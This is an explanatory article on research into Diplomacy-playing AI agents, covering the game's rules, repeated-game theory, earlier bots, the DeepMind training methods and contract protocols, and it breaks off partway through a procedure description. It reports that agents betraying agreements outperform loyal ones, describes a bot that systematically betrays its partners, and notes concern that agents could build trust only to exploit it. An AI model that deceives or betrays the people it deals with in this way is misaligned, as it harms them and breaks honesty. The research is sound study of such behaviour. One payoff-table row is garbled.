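# Keeping, breaking and punishing broken agreements among DeepMind's Diplomacy agents

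## Diplomacy and agreements that nobody enforces

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who negotiate before every move, and no rule obliges them to keep their deals. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and set it in Europe before the First World War. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have written programs for it since the 1980s, and in December 2022 a team at the company DeepMind used it to study when agents built to win keep their word. An agent here is a program that chooses its own moves. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, found that agents that broke their agreements beat agents that always kept them, and that punishing the breach removed most of the advantage. Two members of the team, Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe the game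 as a sandbox for real negotiations, where people also make agreements and then fail to keep them. The reasons for the findings lie partly in the game's rules and partly in older game theory about people who deal with each other repeatedly.

### The rules

Each player commands one of seven powers: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The players draw lots for the countries, which is the only element of chance under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023, sixth edition). The board is a map of provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power can maintain one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, so 12 centres start uncontrolled. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. The surviving players can also agree to share a draw, and a group can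 set a limit of turns or hours, after which the player with the most centres wins.

Each turn stands for six months, either spring or fall. The players first talk, for half an hour before the opening turn and for 15 minutes before each later one. They then secretly write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. After each fall turn, the players count their centres and add or remove units to match. Taking a centre from a rival therefore entitles the new owner to one more unit and the rival to one fewer.

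A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit. Fleets can also carry armies across water. All units have the same strength and only one may stand in a province, so an attacker needs support to push out a defender. A supporting unit gives up its own move and adds its strength to that of another unit, which may belong to a different player.

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020), gives a small example. France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont. Burgundy, which borders Paris, Marseilles and Munich, is empty. If France orders its Paris army to Burgundy and Germany orders its Munich army there too, the two are equally strong, so they bounce and both stay where they were. If France also orders Marseilles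 to support the move from Paris, the French army outnumbers the German one two to one and enters Burgundy. Germany can prevent this only with help. If Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the attack is too weak to capture Marseilles but still cuts the French support, and the two armies heading for Burgundy bounce as before.

The same arithmetic applies when a defender already occupies the province. A German army holding Burgundy can withstand an attack by one French army, but if a second French army supports the attack, the German army must retreat or leave the board. A support order also has to name the exact move it assists. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia and the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support is wasted. Two players who want to help each other therefore have to agree on particular orders for particular units.

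### Why players need each other, and why talk binds nobody

France starts the game with three units, and the other players have 19 between them. It can concentrate two units on one province, but its neighbours can do the same, and attacking on one border leaves it little to guard the others. Anthony and colleagues write that the design of the game prevents any player from winning without help from others. Yet only one player can hold the 18 of 34 centres needed to win. Renegade Game Studios likewise writes in its overview of play that a player needs help to survive but must eventually stand alone to win. An alliance between two players who both want to win outright therefore has to end at some point, and both know this from the first turn.

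During negotiation, players may say anything they like, and nothing they say or sign binds them. They may talk privately in another room, spread rumours, make threats, or draw up secret written treaties. The rulebook includes a lie in one of its examples of how units block each other. Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. Germany believes the promise and orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Neither German unit can move because the Russian army is still in Prussia, so Germany wastes both orders at no loss to Russia.

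Game theorists call communication of this kind cheap talk because it does not by itself change what anyone can do or stands to gain. In Diplomacy the next position depends only on the orders, so talk affects the game only if it leads somebody to write different orders. It can still be worth listening to. If Germany and Italy both want France kept out of Burgundy, Italy has no reason to mislead Germany about an attack on Marseilles, and Germany can plan around it. The Russian promise about Prussia is less credible, because Russia profits from being believed whether or not it keeps the promise.

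Players call this communication "press". Press Diplomacy is the standard game, with a negotiation phase before each move. No-Press Diplomacy removes the negotiation, so a player can still support another player's unit but has to guess where it will be sent. Restricted-Press, an intermediate form for computers, has players exchange messages in a fixed format instead of conversing. Because the legal moves are identical in all three, a researcher can give a No-Press agent a way to make agreements and attribute the change in its results to those agreements.

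Those results are usually win rates, which look low to anyone used to two-player games. If seven equally good players play a long series of games, each with a single winner, each player wins about one game in seven, or 14.3%. An agent that wins 20% of its games is therefore well above an equal share.

### What a learning agent learns

In chess, a player has fewer than 100 legal moves. In Diplomacy, where everyone orders all their units at once, Anthony and colleagues estimate that there are between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders per turn. No program can check them one by one, so the DeepMind agents rely instead on two neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas that a computer fits to examples.

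Given a board position, the policy assigns a probability to each action a player might take. Drawing actions from it produces plausible orders quickly. It also varies the player's actions, which matters because opponents could exploit a player who always did the same thing in the same position. The value function estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. A program can use both to evaluate a candidate set of orders. It draws likely orders for the other six players from the policy, works out the resulting position from the rules, and applies the value function to that position.

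Reinforcement learning improves such functions through play. The program adjusts its networks so that actions that led to better results become more probable. Anthony and colleagues first trained their networks to imitate human players, then repeated a cycle. In each round, the program used its current policy and value function to find orders somewhat better than the policy alone would give, and played many games against itself with those orders. The researchers then trained a new policy to predict the orders and a new value function to predict who won.

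The agents are trained to increase their chance of winning, and nothing in the training separately rewards honesty. Breaking an agreement therefore counts against an action only to the extent that it makes the agent less likely to win. If such an agent keeps its word, either a programmer has made it do so or the other players respond to betrayal in ways that lower its chance of winning.

### How future punishment can sustain cooperation

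The standard model of the second possibility is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and no contract holds them to either choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, use these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
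| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 1 less than A would lose by trusting: 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The lower-left entry is 3 for A and 0 for B, the reverse of the upper right. A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. Whatever B does, A gains a point by defecting (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. A promise to cooperate does not help, since each player gains by breaking it.

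Repetition changes this. Suppose that after every round the players meet again with probability δ, and that both use permanent punishment, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps faith expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

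Keeping the agreement is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least ½. Defecting gains one point now and loses one point in each later round, and at δ = ½ the players can expect one later round. With δ at 0.8, the value in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments, keeping the agreement yields 10 points and defecting yields 7. With δ at 0.25, keeping it yields 2.67 and defecting yields 3.33. The threshold also depends on how much a player gets for defecting. If that were 4 points instead of 3, δ would have to be at least ⅔.

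The threat of permanent defection is credible because a player facing it can do no better than defect in return. But two players who defect from the start are in equilibrium too, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The players must also be unsure when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, however, people generally play long games of fixed length much like games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

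Permanent punishment is the harshest response to a breach. Tit-for-tat is milder. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous when it won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the second against a field of 63 entries. With the payoffs above, it deters a first defection as well as permanent punishment does. Someone who defects once against it and then cooperates receives 3 and 0 over two rounds instead of 2 and 2, gaining a point now and losing two in the next round if there is one. Again, the defector comes out ahead only when δ is below one half.

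Tit-for-tat lets a defector return to cooperation, whereas under permanent punishment a single defection, even by mistake, ends cooperation for good. But two tit-for-tat players who occasionally defect by mistake fall into long runs of alternating retaliation, and over a long game they average only 1.5 points a round, no better than choosing at random. Forgiving some defections fixes this but risks encouraging more of them. Tit-for-tat is also not the best strategy in general, since how well a strategy does depends on which others it plays against. In a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's, it came fourteenth out of 50.

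### Where Diplomacy departs from the model

Mistakes of this sort are a smaller problem in Diplomacy, because the players reveal their written orders. If a partner's promised move bounces, the other players can still see that the partner ordered it. In most other respects, the game is less favourable to cooperation than the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players face the same payoffs every time.

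In Diplomacy, the gain from betraying an ally changes each turn with the position. An ally's centre may be well guarded for years and then undefended for one season. A betrayal also changes the balance of power between the two players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a defection can retaliate at full strength in the next round, but a Diplomacy player who has just lost two centres has fewer units to retaliate with, and the betrayer may have more. If the victim is eliminated, only the remaining players can punish the betrayer, and they may not know about the promise if the two allies made it in private.

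Punishing a traitor in Diplomacy can also hurt the punisher. A player who sends armies after the traitor cannot use them elsewhere, and the main beneficiary may be a third power that stayed out of the quarrel. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, retaliation is in the punisher's own interest, because a player who defects against a defector gets 1 instead of 0.

The calculation above treats δ as a fixed number that the players cannot influence, but in Diplomacy a betrayal can end the game. Suppose a player holds 16 centres in the fall and an ally has left two more undefended. Taking both wins the game immediately, so the ally has no turn left to retaliate. Earlier in the game, with 8 centres and six wary opponents, the same move would leave the others many turns to respond.

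## Before 2022: programs that could not break a deal or could not talk

To find out when breaking an agreement helps a player in Diplomacy, a researcher needs programs that can make agreements, break them, and play well enough for their choices to be good evidence. Programs written before 2022 each lacked at least one of these abilities. Negotiating programs date back to the 1980s, and a few could break agreements, but only by following hand-written rules. The strongest programs that learned the game from data could not communicate at all.

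### Diplomat

Danny Loeb, who later built a negotiating program, repeats a legend that a program played in the first game of Diplomacy by post, in 1963, and was eliminated by 1903, the third year of play on the game's calendar. In 1982 the publisher Avalon Hill sold *Computer Diplomacy*, which served mainly as a referee and played poorly. Sarit Kraus, Eithan Ephrati and Daniel Lehmann spent three years at the Hebrew University developing a far more ambitious program called Diplomat. In *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* (1988), Kraus and Lehmann contrast it with chess programs. They write that a Diplomacy player has to choose intermediate goals and then either explain them to possible allies or hide them.

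Diplomat exchanged messages with human players in a formal language of declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. Some suggestions were general, such as a proposal from England to France to cooperate against Germany. In a more detailed one, Turkey tells Russia that Turkey will attack Serbia with Russia's help and that the Russian unit in Warsaw will move to Galicia.

Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, in *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (1989), explain how the program chose its answers. It checked a general suggestion only quickly, and kept negotiating if there was some hope of profit. With a detailed suggestion, it first filled in whatever the message left out. It then looked for a complete plan that contained every order the message named and none that the message excluded. Finally, it estimated what both sides would gain or lose from that plan and compared the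 plan with the alternatives.

Diplomat could break its agreements, and Kraus and colleagues write that it did so as human players do. Its programmers gave it adjustable settings for aggressiveness, loyalty and willingness to take risks. It also estimated the other players' loyalty from their moves and messages. While negotiating, it treated each agreed detail as valid until the other side said or did something to contradict it, as the researchers had found human negotiators do.

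Over 63 signed agreements, Diplomat correctly predicted 92% of the time whether its ally meant to keep the deal. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many allies were loyal. If nine in ten were, always predicting loyalty would have been right nearly as often. The researchers also tested Diplomat over 100 seasons and concluded that it played better than an experienced human player, but 100 seasons is only 50 game years, or a handful of games. In *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), Kraus and Lehmann repeat that it consistently beat human players, and they count keeping and breaking promises among the essentials of good play. The reported tests did not compare a loyal Diplomat with a disloyal one, so they cannot show whether breaking agreements helped it.

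### DAIDE and DipBlue

Diplomat ran on its makers' own system, which made it hard to compare with other programs. From 2002, the Diplomacy Artificial Intelligence Development Environment (DAIDE) offered a shared system. Its server checks orders, works out the new position and carries messages between programs. The message language has 15 levels, from no communication to free text, so programmers can choose how much of it their program handles.

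DumbBot, the most popular DAIDE program, did not negotiate. BlabBot added negotiation to it. *DipBlue* (2015), by Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, describes how BlabBot offered peace to everybody and then betrayed its partners one by one, usually starting with the strongest. Their program, also called DipBlue, went further by tracking trust. It ran on DipGame, a later system with its own message language, and could ask other players for peace, an alliance against a common enemy, or a particular order.

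DipBlue gave every opponent a trust score, which started at 1. The score fell when the opponent attacked or broke an agreement, and rose when it kept an agreement or was a neighbour that refrained from attacking. An attack by a trusted player lowered the score more than the same attack by a known enemy. When choosing its orders, DipBlue valued attacks on trusted players less and attacks on distrusted players more. The scores also affected how much weight it gave to its own promises, so it could accept a deal with a friendly player and drop it later because trust had fallen. The procedure did not calculate whether betrayal would improve DipBlue's chance of winning.

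Ferreira and colleagues ran 70 games in each of nine line-ups and compared average finishing positions, where 1 is best and 4 is average. Against six DumbBots, which could not negotiate, DipBlue averaged 4.63. A version without negotiation or trust scores did slightly better, at 4.3, so reacting to attacks with distrust seems to have been a handicap. DipBlue did best when one of its opponents was Naive, a program that made deals but could not detect when a partner broke them. It did worse when a second DipBlue replaced Naive.

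Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a player gains less from betrayal when the victim can notice it. That is plausible, but the second DipBlue could betray as well as detect betrayal, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of retaliation from the effect of being betrayed. The other five players were DumbBots, so none of them could make a deal with the victim or refuse one to the traitor.

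### BANDANA and the negotiation competitions

Another group of researchers removed betrayal from the game in the Basic Environment for Diplomacy Playing Automated Negotiating Agents (BANDANA), which lets programs make two kinds of promise. An order commitment is a promise to give a particular order in a given season and year, for instance that a French unit will support a move from Vienna to Galicia in spring 1903. A demilitarised zone obliges certain powers to stay out of certain provinces for a given season and year. A deal can combine any number of both. Like the contracts that DeepMind later used, these promises limit what a player may order.

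BANDANA was the basis for a Diplomacy league in the 2017 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual event for negotiating programs. Entrants wrote only the part of a program that proposes and accepts deals. An existing program, D-Brane, chose the orders for all of them, so that differences in the results would come from negotiation and not from tactics. D-Brane always obeyed the deals. According to *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019), if an entrant playing France had promised to move a unit from Belgium to Holland, it could not break that promise, nor could it then promise to move the same unit to Picardy.

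Tan's entry, Agent Madoff, negotiated by simple rules. It scored each province by whether it was a supply centre and how many supply centres it bordered. It also kept a friendliness score for each power, adding 5 points when that power supported it and subtracting 10 when that power attacked it. When another player asked it to support a move into an occupied province, it computed a probability of accepting. Half the weight went to how little it needed the unit elsewhere, and the other half to the friendliness and strength of both the player asking and the player under attack. Because no player could break a deal, Agent Madoff used the friendliness scores only to choose partners.

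Frigate, by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita, won the 2017 contest and Agent Madoff came second, according to the *BANDANA* page of IIIA-CSIC, the Spanish research institute that hosts the software. The 2018 contest had no winner. Dave de Jonge and colleagues review both years in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018) and report that no entry significantly improved on a program that did not negotiate. Kawata and Fujita won again in 2019.

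Because every promise was certain to hold, the poor results of 2017 and 2018 must have come from difficulty in finding deals worth making or in getting others to agree to them, not from distrust. A program can easily list possible deals, but to choose among them it needs a good estimate of how each would affect its chance of winning, and the entrants had only rules of thumb.

Some later evidence suggests that fluent conversation does not solve this problem either. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, negotiates with people in ordinary language. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined how well it communicates, since the original evaluation had only measured how often it won. USC Viterbi's summary of that work, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), reports that Cicero's score did not change significantly when the researchers restricted or blocked its messages. The human players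 were more deceptive than Cicero, and more often on purpose. They were also more persuasive and easier to persuade.

### DipNet

The second line of work began in 2019, when Philip Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network, DipNet, on about 150,000 human games. DipNet takes the board position, including which provinces border each other, and predicts the orders a human player would give. It beat all earlier programs by a wide margin, but it played only No-Press Diplomacy.

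Imitation also limits what researchers can learn about incentives from such a program. A network that copies human orders will reproduce human cooperation and treachery whether or not either helps it win. Paquette and colleagues tried to improve DipNet with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, but it did not become significantly stronger. Anthony and colleagues found the same with their own improved network, and they point out that without agents that can pursue their own advantage, researchers cannot study what happens when the players' interests partly conflict.

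### Sampled Best Response

Their solution was a different way of finding better orders. A best response is the policy that gives a player the highest expected result against the policies of the others. Computing one exactly is impossible in Diplomacy, so Anthony and colleagues used an approximation, Sampled Best Response (SBR). It needs a base policy, which predicts the opponents, a candidate policy, which suggests orders for the player, and a value function. In a position *s*, it works as follows:

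1. Draw *B* sets of orders for the other six players from the base policy. Call them b₁ to b_B.
2. Draw *C* possible sets of orders for the player from the candidate policy.
3. Combine each candidate *c* with each of the *B* sets and use the rules of the game to find the next position, T(s, (c, b_k)).
4. Apply the value function *v* to each resulting position and average the results for each candidate:

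   Q(c) = (1/B) × [v(T(s, (c, b₁))) + … + v(T(s, (c, b_B)))].

5. Play the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose France is choosing between a supported attack on Burgundy and a cautious defence, and SBR has drawn three samples of what the other players might do. If France attacks, the value function estimates its chance of winning at 20% in the first sample, 22% in the second and 9% in the third, where Italy cuts the support. The average is 17%. The defence yields 15%, 16% and 17%, an average of 16%, so SBR chooses the attack. SBR tests both options against the same three samples so that a lucky draw doesn't favour one of them.

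SBR can only choose among the orders it has sampled, so a weak candidate policy limits how good the result can be. It also simulates only one turn, so it accounts for retaliation two years after an attack only to the extent that the value function has learned that players in such positions tend to lose. How strongly future punishment deters an agent that uses SBR from betraying a partner therefore depends on the value function.

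### Best response policy iteration

SBR improves a single decision. To improve the networks themselves, Anthony and colleagues used SBR to choose the orders in each round of self-play, then trained the next networks on those games. They called this method best response policy iteration.

In the simplest version, iterated best response (IBR), the agent always responds to the latest policy. This can make the policies cycle. The researchers illustrate this with Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. With two players and three fields, someone who places x, y and z coins loses to an opponent who places x + 1, y + 1 and z − 2. That division can be beaten in turn, and so on without end. In their Blotto experiments, players who repeatedly switched to an exact best response made no progress.

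An older remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the whole history of the opponents' strategies instead of only the most recent one. Anthony and colleagues built two versions, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 (fictitious play policy iteration). In FPPI-1, a single network learns to imitate the average of all the best responses so far, including old and weak ones. In FPPI-2, the network learns only the newest best response, and the researchers keep the old networks as opponents. For each sample, they pick one of these networks at random and draw every player's orders from it, so that the six opponents play as if from the same stage of training.

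Iterated best response worked surprisingly well in Diplomacy. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of sampled best response, which can choose different orders in the same position and so produces a more varied policy than an exact best response would.

### One agent against six

To compare two types of agent, the researchers had one agent of the first type play against six of the second, with countries assigned at random. Each player scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If nobody had won after about 80 game-years, each of the *n* surviving players scored 1/*n*. The "win rates" in the paper are averages of these scores. The seven scores in a game always add up to 1, so an equal share is one seventh, or about 14.3%.

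The table below gives some of the results. The margin of error is half a percentage point, or five points in the games against Albert, the strongest of the older rule-based programs.

| One agent of this type | vs six DipNet | vs six FPPI-1 | vs six IBR | vs six FPPI-2 | vs six Albert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 42.0% |
| FPPI-1 | 30.1% | 13.4% | 7.0% | 6.1% | 64.5% |
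| IBR | 23.3% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 65.8% |
| FPPI-2 | 20.4% | 13.5% | 15.3% | 13.5% | 68.7% |

One FPPI-2 agent scored 20.4% against six DipNet agents, while one DipNet agent scored only 1.4% against six FPPI-2 agents. A revised version of the paper by Anthony and colleagues gives 19.4% and 0.8%. They regard FPPI-2 as their best method, although FPPI-1 scored higher against DipNet, at 30.1%. FPPI-1 was weak against the other learning agents, so an agent's apparent strength depends on its six opponents.

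These tests also bear on a question from evolutionary game theory: whether a rare newcomer can spread through a large population in which nearly every agent is of one type. In such a population, successful types become more common, for example because people copy them. A newcomer will usually face six opponents of the common type, and it spreads if it scores better than they do. Biologists then say that it can invade the population. A strategy that no rare newcomer can invade is evolutionarily stable.

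The seven agents' scores add up to 100%, so a newcomer does better than its opponents' average, and can invade their population, if it scores more than one seventh, or 14.3%. One FPPI-2 agent scores 20.4% against six DipNet agents, which average 13.3%, so it can invade. One DipNet agent scores 1.4% against six FPPI-2 agents, which average 16.4%, so it cannot.

The same test works for honesty: place one dishonest agent among six honest ones and measure how well it does. Seven identical agents always average one seventh of the points, however well or badly they cooperate, so their average score can't show whether honesty would survive a dishonest newcomer. Anthony and colleagues note that conditional cooperators such as tit-for-tat can be harder to invade than agents that always cooperate.

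A one-against-six test is limited evidence of stability. It covers only the newcomers that somebody has thought to try, and only the start of an invasion, when newcomers are too rare to meet each other. An agent that profits from six trusting opponents might do badly once two or three of its own kind are in the same game. The 14.3% threshold is also slightly off for some of these agents. One FPPI-2 agent scored 13.5% against six from another training run, probably because those six had trained together without it.

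### How easily an opponent could exploit the agents

Anthony and colleagues also tested how badly a single player could exploit six copies of an agent. They used SBR to choose that player's moves, with the agent's own policy predicting the copies' moves and its own value function evaluating the results. Half of the candidate orders came from the network that imitates people. The strongest exploiter won 48% of the time, more than three times an equal share, which left the six copies with less than 9% each. SBR finds only an approximate best response, so a better exploiter might win even more often.

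This exploiter could consult the agent's networks, which real opponents cannot do. The researchers therefore tried a second exploiter that took its value function from a separate training run and saw only a few samples of the agent's likely orders. Against FPPI-2, it exceeded an equal share by about 2 percentage points with one sample and 14 points with four. Training made the agents less vulnerable to this second exploiter but hardly affected the strongest exploit. An agent that beats every opponent in the table can still lose heavily to one designed to exploit it.

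Although the agents could not talk, they did not treat everyone as an enemy. Anthony and colleagues counted two powers as in conflict if either sent a unit into a province the other's unit occupied or into one of the other's supply centres, or helped another power do so. Compared with the network that only imitated people, the trained agents were at peace with fewer of the neighbours they could have attacked, but peace in one turn predicted peace in the next equally well. They supported other players' moves more often but other players' defences less often. Lasting peace between neighbours does not necessarily mean a tacit alliance, since both powers may be busy on other fronts.

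Anthony and colleagues saw these agents as a first step towards programs that could play the full game. They warned that agents able to communicate may learn to establish trust, and might then exploit it to mislead other players and gain an advantage. They proposed using games like Diplomacy to study how such manipulation arises and how to detect it, so that people know how to limit it in real applications.

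## 2022: agents that negotiate binding contracts

Kramár and colleagues took the No-Press agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained and gave them a way to make agreements, without training the policy and value networks any further. The agents negotiate using hand-written procedures that consult those networks. The silent agents in the experiments have the same networks and also use SBR to choose their orders, so any difference in results between silent and negotiating agents comes from the agreements.

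In the first experiments, all agreements are binding. The agents, called Baseline Negotiators, never consider an order that their contracts forbid. The organisers of the BANDANA competitions had made the same simplification. In both cases, it shows how much agreements help players who can be sure the others will keep them.

### Contracts as restrictions on moves

An action in this setting is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. Let A_i(s) be the set of actions that the rules allow player *i* in position *s*. A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair

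D = (R_i, R_j), with R_i ⊆ A_i(s) and R_j ⊆ A_j(s).

A contract is between two players and covers only the coming turn. It gives each player *i* a set R_i of actions that the player may still take, and any other action violates the contract.

In an example from Bachrach and Kramár, Red promises that its unit in Ruhr will not move to Burgundy and that its unit in Piedmont will move to Marseilles. Green promises to move its unit from Brest to Gascony. R_Red then contains every set of orders that meets both of Red's conditions, whatever Red's other units do. A much stricter contract can limit R_i to a single action, which commits player *i* to an exact order for every unit.

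To obey a contract, an agent needs a version of its policy that produces only permitted actions. It gets one by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescaling the rest so that they again add up to 1:

- for an action *a* in R_i, the new probability is π_i(s, a) divided by the sum of π_i(s, a′) over all actions a′ in R_i;
- for any other action, it is 0.

Suppose the policy gives four actions probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a contract forbids the first. The other three add up to 60%, so dividing each by 0.6 gives 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%. The second action is still three times as likely as the fourth. The agent needs no new training, because the program can remove the forbidden actions just before the network turns its raw scores into probabilities.

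After negotiations end, a Baseline Negotiator without a contract uses SBR as a silent agent would. If it has a contract, it draws its own candidate orders from its restricted policy and its partner's likely orders from the partner's. If it has several contracts, it considers only actions that all of them permit, and if there is only one such action, it plays it.

A contract therefore also lets the agent rule out some of its partner's possible next moves. In the earlier example of SBR, one sample in which Italy cut the French support brought the average value of France's attack down to 17%. If Italy has promised not to attack Marseilles, France no longer draws such samples. The other two samples average 21%, which makes the attack much more attractive.

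### Mutual Proposal and the Peace contract

Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols, which are sets of rules for how players reach agreements. In the simpler one, Mutual Proposal, only one contract is possible between any two players, so nobody can make a counter-offer. Each player chooses which of the other six to propose a contract to, and two players have a deal only if both propose it. A player can have contracts with all six others at once, so up to 21 contracts can be in force on the same turn.

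For Diplomacy, the researchers used a contract they called Peace. A player violates peace with a partner if one of its units does any of the following:

- tries to move into a province that the partner's unit occupies;
- enters or holds a supply centre that the partner owns;
- helps another unit to do either of these things.

The rule about holding matters because supply centres change owners only after the fall turn. If a French unit enters a German centre in spring, the centre still belongs to Germany, and under a Peace contract the unit has to leave. The rule about helping stops a player from supporting a third power's attack on the partner.

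Players with a peace contract can still conflict in many ways. For example, France and Germany can both order an army to Burgundy when it is empty, because it is not a supply centre, and the two armies will bounce. The contract also doesn't require either side to support the other's moves.

### Restriction Simulation Sampling

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, an agent uses a procedure called Restriction Simulation Sampling (RSS) to judge whether peace with each of the other players would improve its own chance of winning. France, for example, would use RSS to decide whether it is more likely to win if it is at peace with Italy.

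1. France draws a number of samples of what all seven players might do next, using their unrestricted policies. It works out the position that each sample leads to, applies the value function, and averages its own estimated chance of winning.
2. It returns to the same samples and looks for French and Italian actions that would violate the peace. It replaces each of these with an action drawn from the restricted policy, and leaves everything else alone.
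3. It works out the new positions and averages its chance of winning again.
4. If the second average is higher than the first, France proposes peace.

Italy does the same calculation with its own chance of winning. The two make peace only if both expect to gain.

Using the same samples twice makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose that in 90 of 100 samples, neither France nor Italy would have attacked the other. Those 90 contribute equally to both averages and cancel out, so the difference depends only on the ten samples that peace would change. If the second average used fresh samples, chance differences in what Russia or Turkey did could easily outweigh the effect of peace between France and Italy.

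RSS relies on some strong simplifications. It evaluates each contract as if nobody would make any other, so France does not consider that peace with Italy might be worth more if it also had peace with Germany. It looks only one turn ahead. The value function was trained on games without contracts, so it estimates the value of the resulting position as if the players would make no more contracts, even though they can renew the peace every turn. And because RSS checks only whether the second average is higher, even a negligible gain leads to a proposal.

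### Propose-Choose

In the second protocol, Propose-Choose, a contract fixes the orders for all of both players' units for the coming turn. Each player may first propose one contract to each of the other six, so it may have up to 12 to consider, six that it proposed and six that it received. It then chooses one, and two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract. Since each player can make at most one deal a turn, the seven players can make at most three in total.

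Two players could easily choose each other but disagree about whose proposal to adopt, so each player can indicate that it would accept either one. If both do so but prefer different proposals, the program picks one at random.

Each player can choose only one contract, so a proposer has to consider the other side's gain as well as its own. If France offers Germany a deal that mostly benefits France, Germany will probably choose a better offer from another player.

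The agent also has a huge number of contracts to choose from. If two players had only 1,000 possible actions each, they could make a million different contracts, since any action by one can be paired with any action by the other. The agent therefore needs a way to find a few promising deals and a rule for comparing them. The rule comes from an older branch of game theory.

### Nash's bargaining solution

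Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what agreement two rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect to reach. His answer was the agreement with the largest product of gains. If an agreement is worth u_i and u_j to the two sides, and having no agreement is worth d_i and d_j, they should choose the one that maximises

(u_i − d_i) × (u_j − d_j),

considering only agreements that leave neither side worse off. For the Diplomacy agents, *u* and *d* are estimated chances of winning. The value of having no agreement is called the no-deal baseline, or, in the language of negotiation manuals, the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

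Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter goods but have no money. In the best exchange, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The product would fall to 42 if Jack also gave up his hat (gains of 14 for Bill and 3 for Jack) or if he kept the knife (gains of 6 and 7).

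Why multiply the gains instead of adding them, for example? Nash started from a few conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only the product meets them all. *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture notes, lists four:

- No other available outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- If the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
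- Changing the scale on which one side's benefits are measured does not change the outcome.
- Removing outcomes that the two would not have chosen does not change their choice.

The proof starts by scaling each side's gains so that having no agreement gives both sides 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives both 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that nearly always picked the agreement worth 1 to each and occasionally picked the other would give expected gains whose product was greater than 1. The set of agreements can therefore be enlarged to a square that treats both sides alike and in which no gains add up to more than 2. By the first two conditions, the solution for the square must be 1 for each. By the last condition, removing the extra agreements doesn't change the solution, so it is also 1 for each in the original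 problem.

The condition about scales is useful in Diplomacy, where a leading player might have a 40% chance of winning and a weak one 4%. One percentage point means far more to the weak player. If we counted that player's gains in tenths of a point, every product would be ten times larger and the ranking of the deals would stay the same, but a ranking based on sums could easily change.

The theorem does not fully apply to the agents, because it assumes that the two sides can agree on a lottery between any two outcomes, while a Diplomacy contract specifies definite orders. Suppose the only deals available give France 4 points and Germany 2, or France 2 and Germany 4. A coin toss between them would be worth 3 points to each side, but no single contract is. The agents can get such a coin toss only when Propose-Choose chooses randomly between two acceptable proposals.

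### An example with three deals

In this example with invented numbers, France and Germany are considering three contracts. Without a deal, France has a 15% chance of winning and Germany has a 12% chance.

| Deal | France's chance | Germany's chance | France's gain | Germany's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 13% | 10 points | 1 point | 10 |
| B | 20% | 16% | 5 points | 4 points | **20** |
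| C | 17% | 18% | 2 points | 6 points | 12 |

Deal B has the highest product, so France proposes it. France would do best under deal A, which also has the largest total gain, 11 points against 9 for B. But Germany gains only one point from A and would probably prefer an offer from another player. If France proposes A and Germany rejects it, France gains nothing.

### Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling

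The procedure that finds and scores such deals is called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling (MBDS). For France and Germany, it works as follows:

1. Draw samples of what all the players might do, to represent the other five while France and Germany negotiate.
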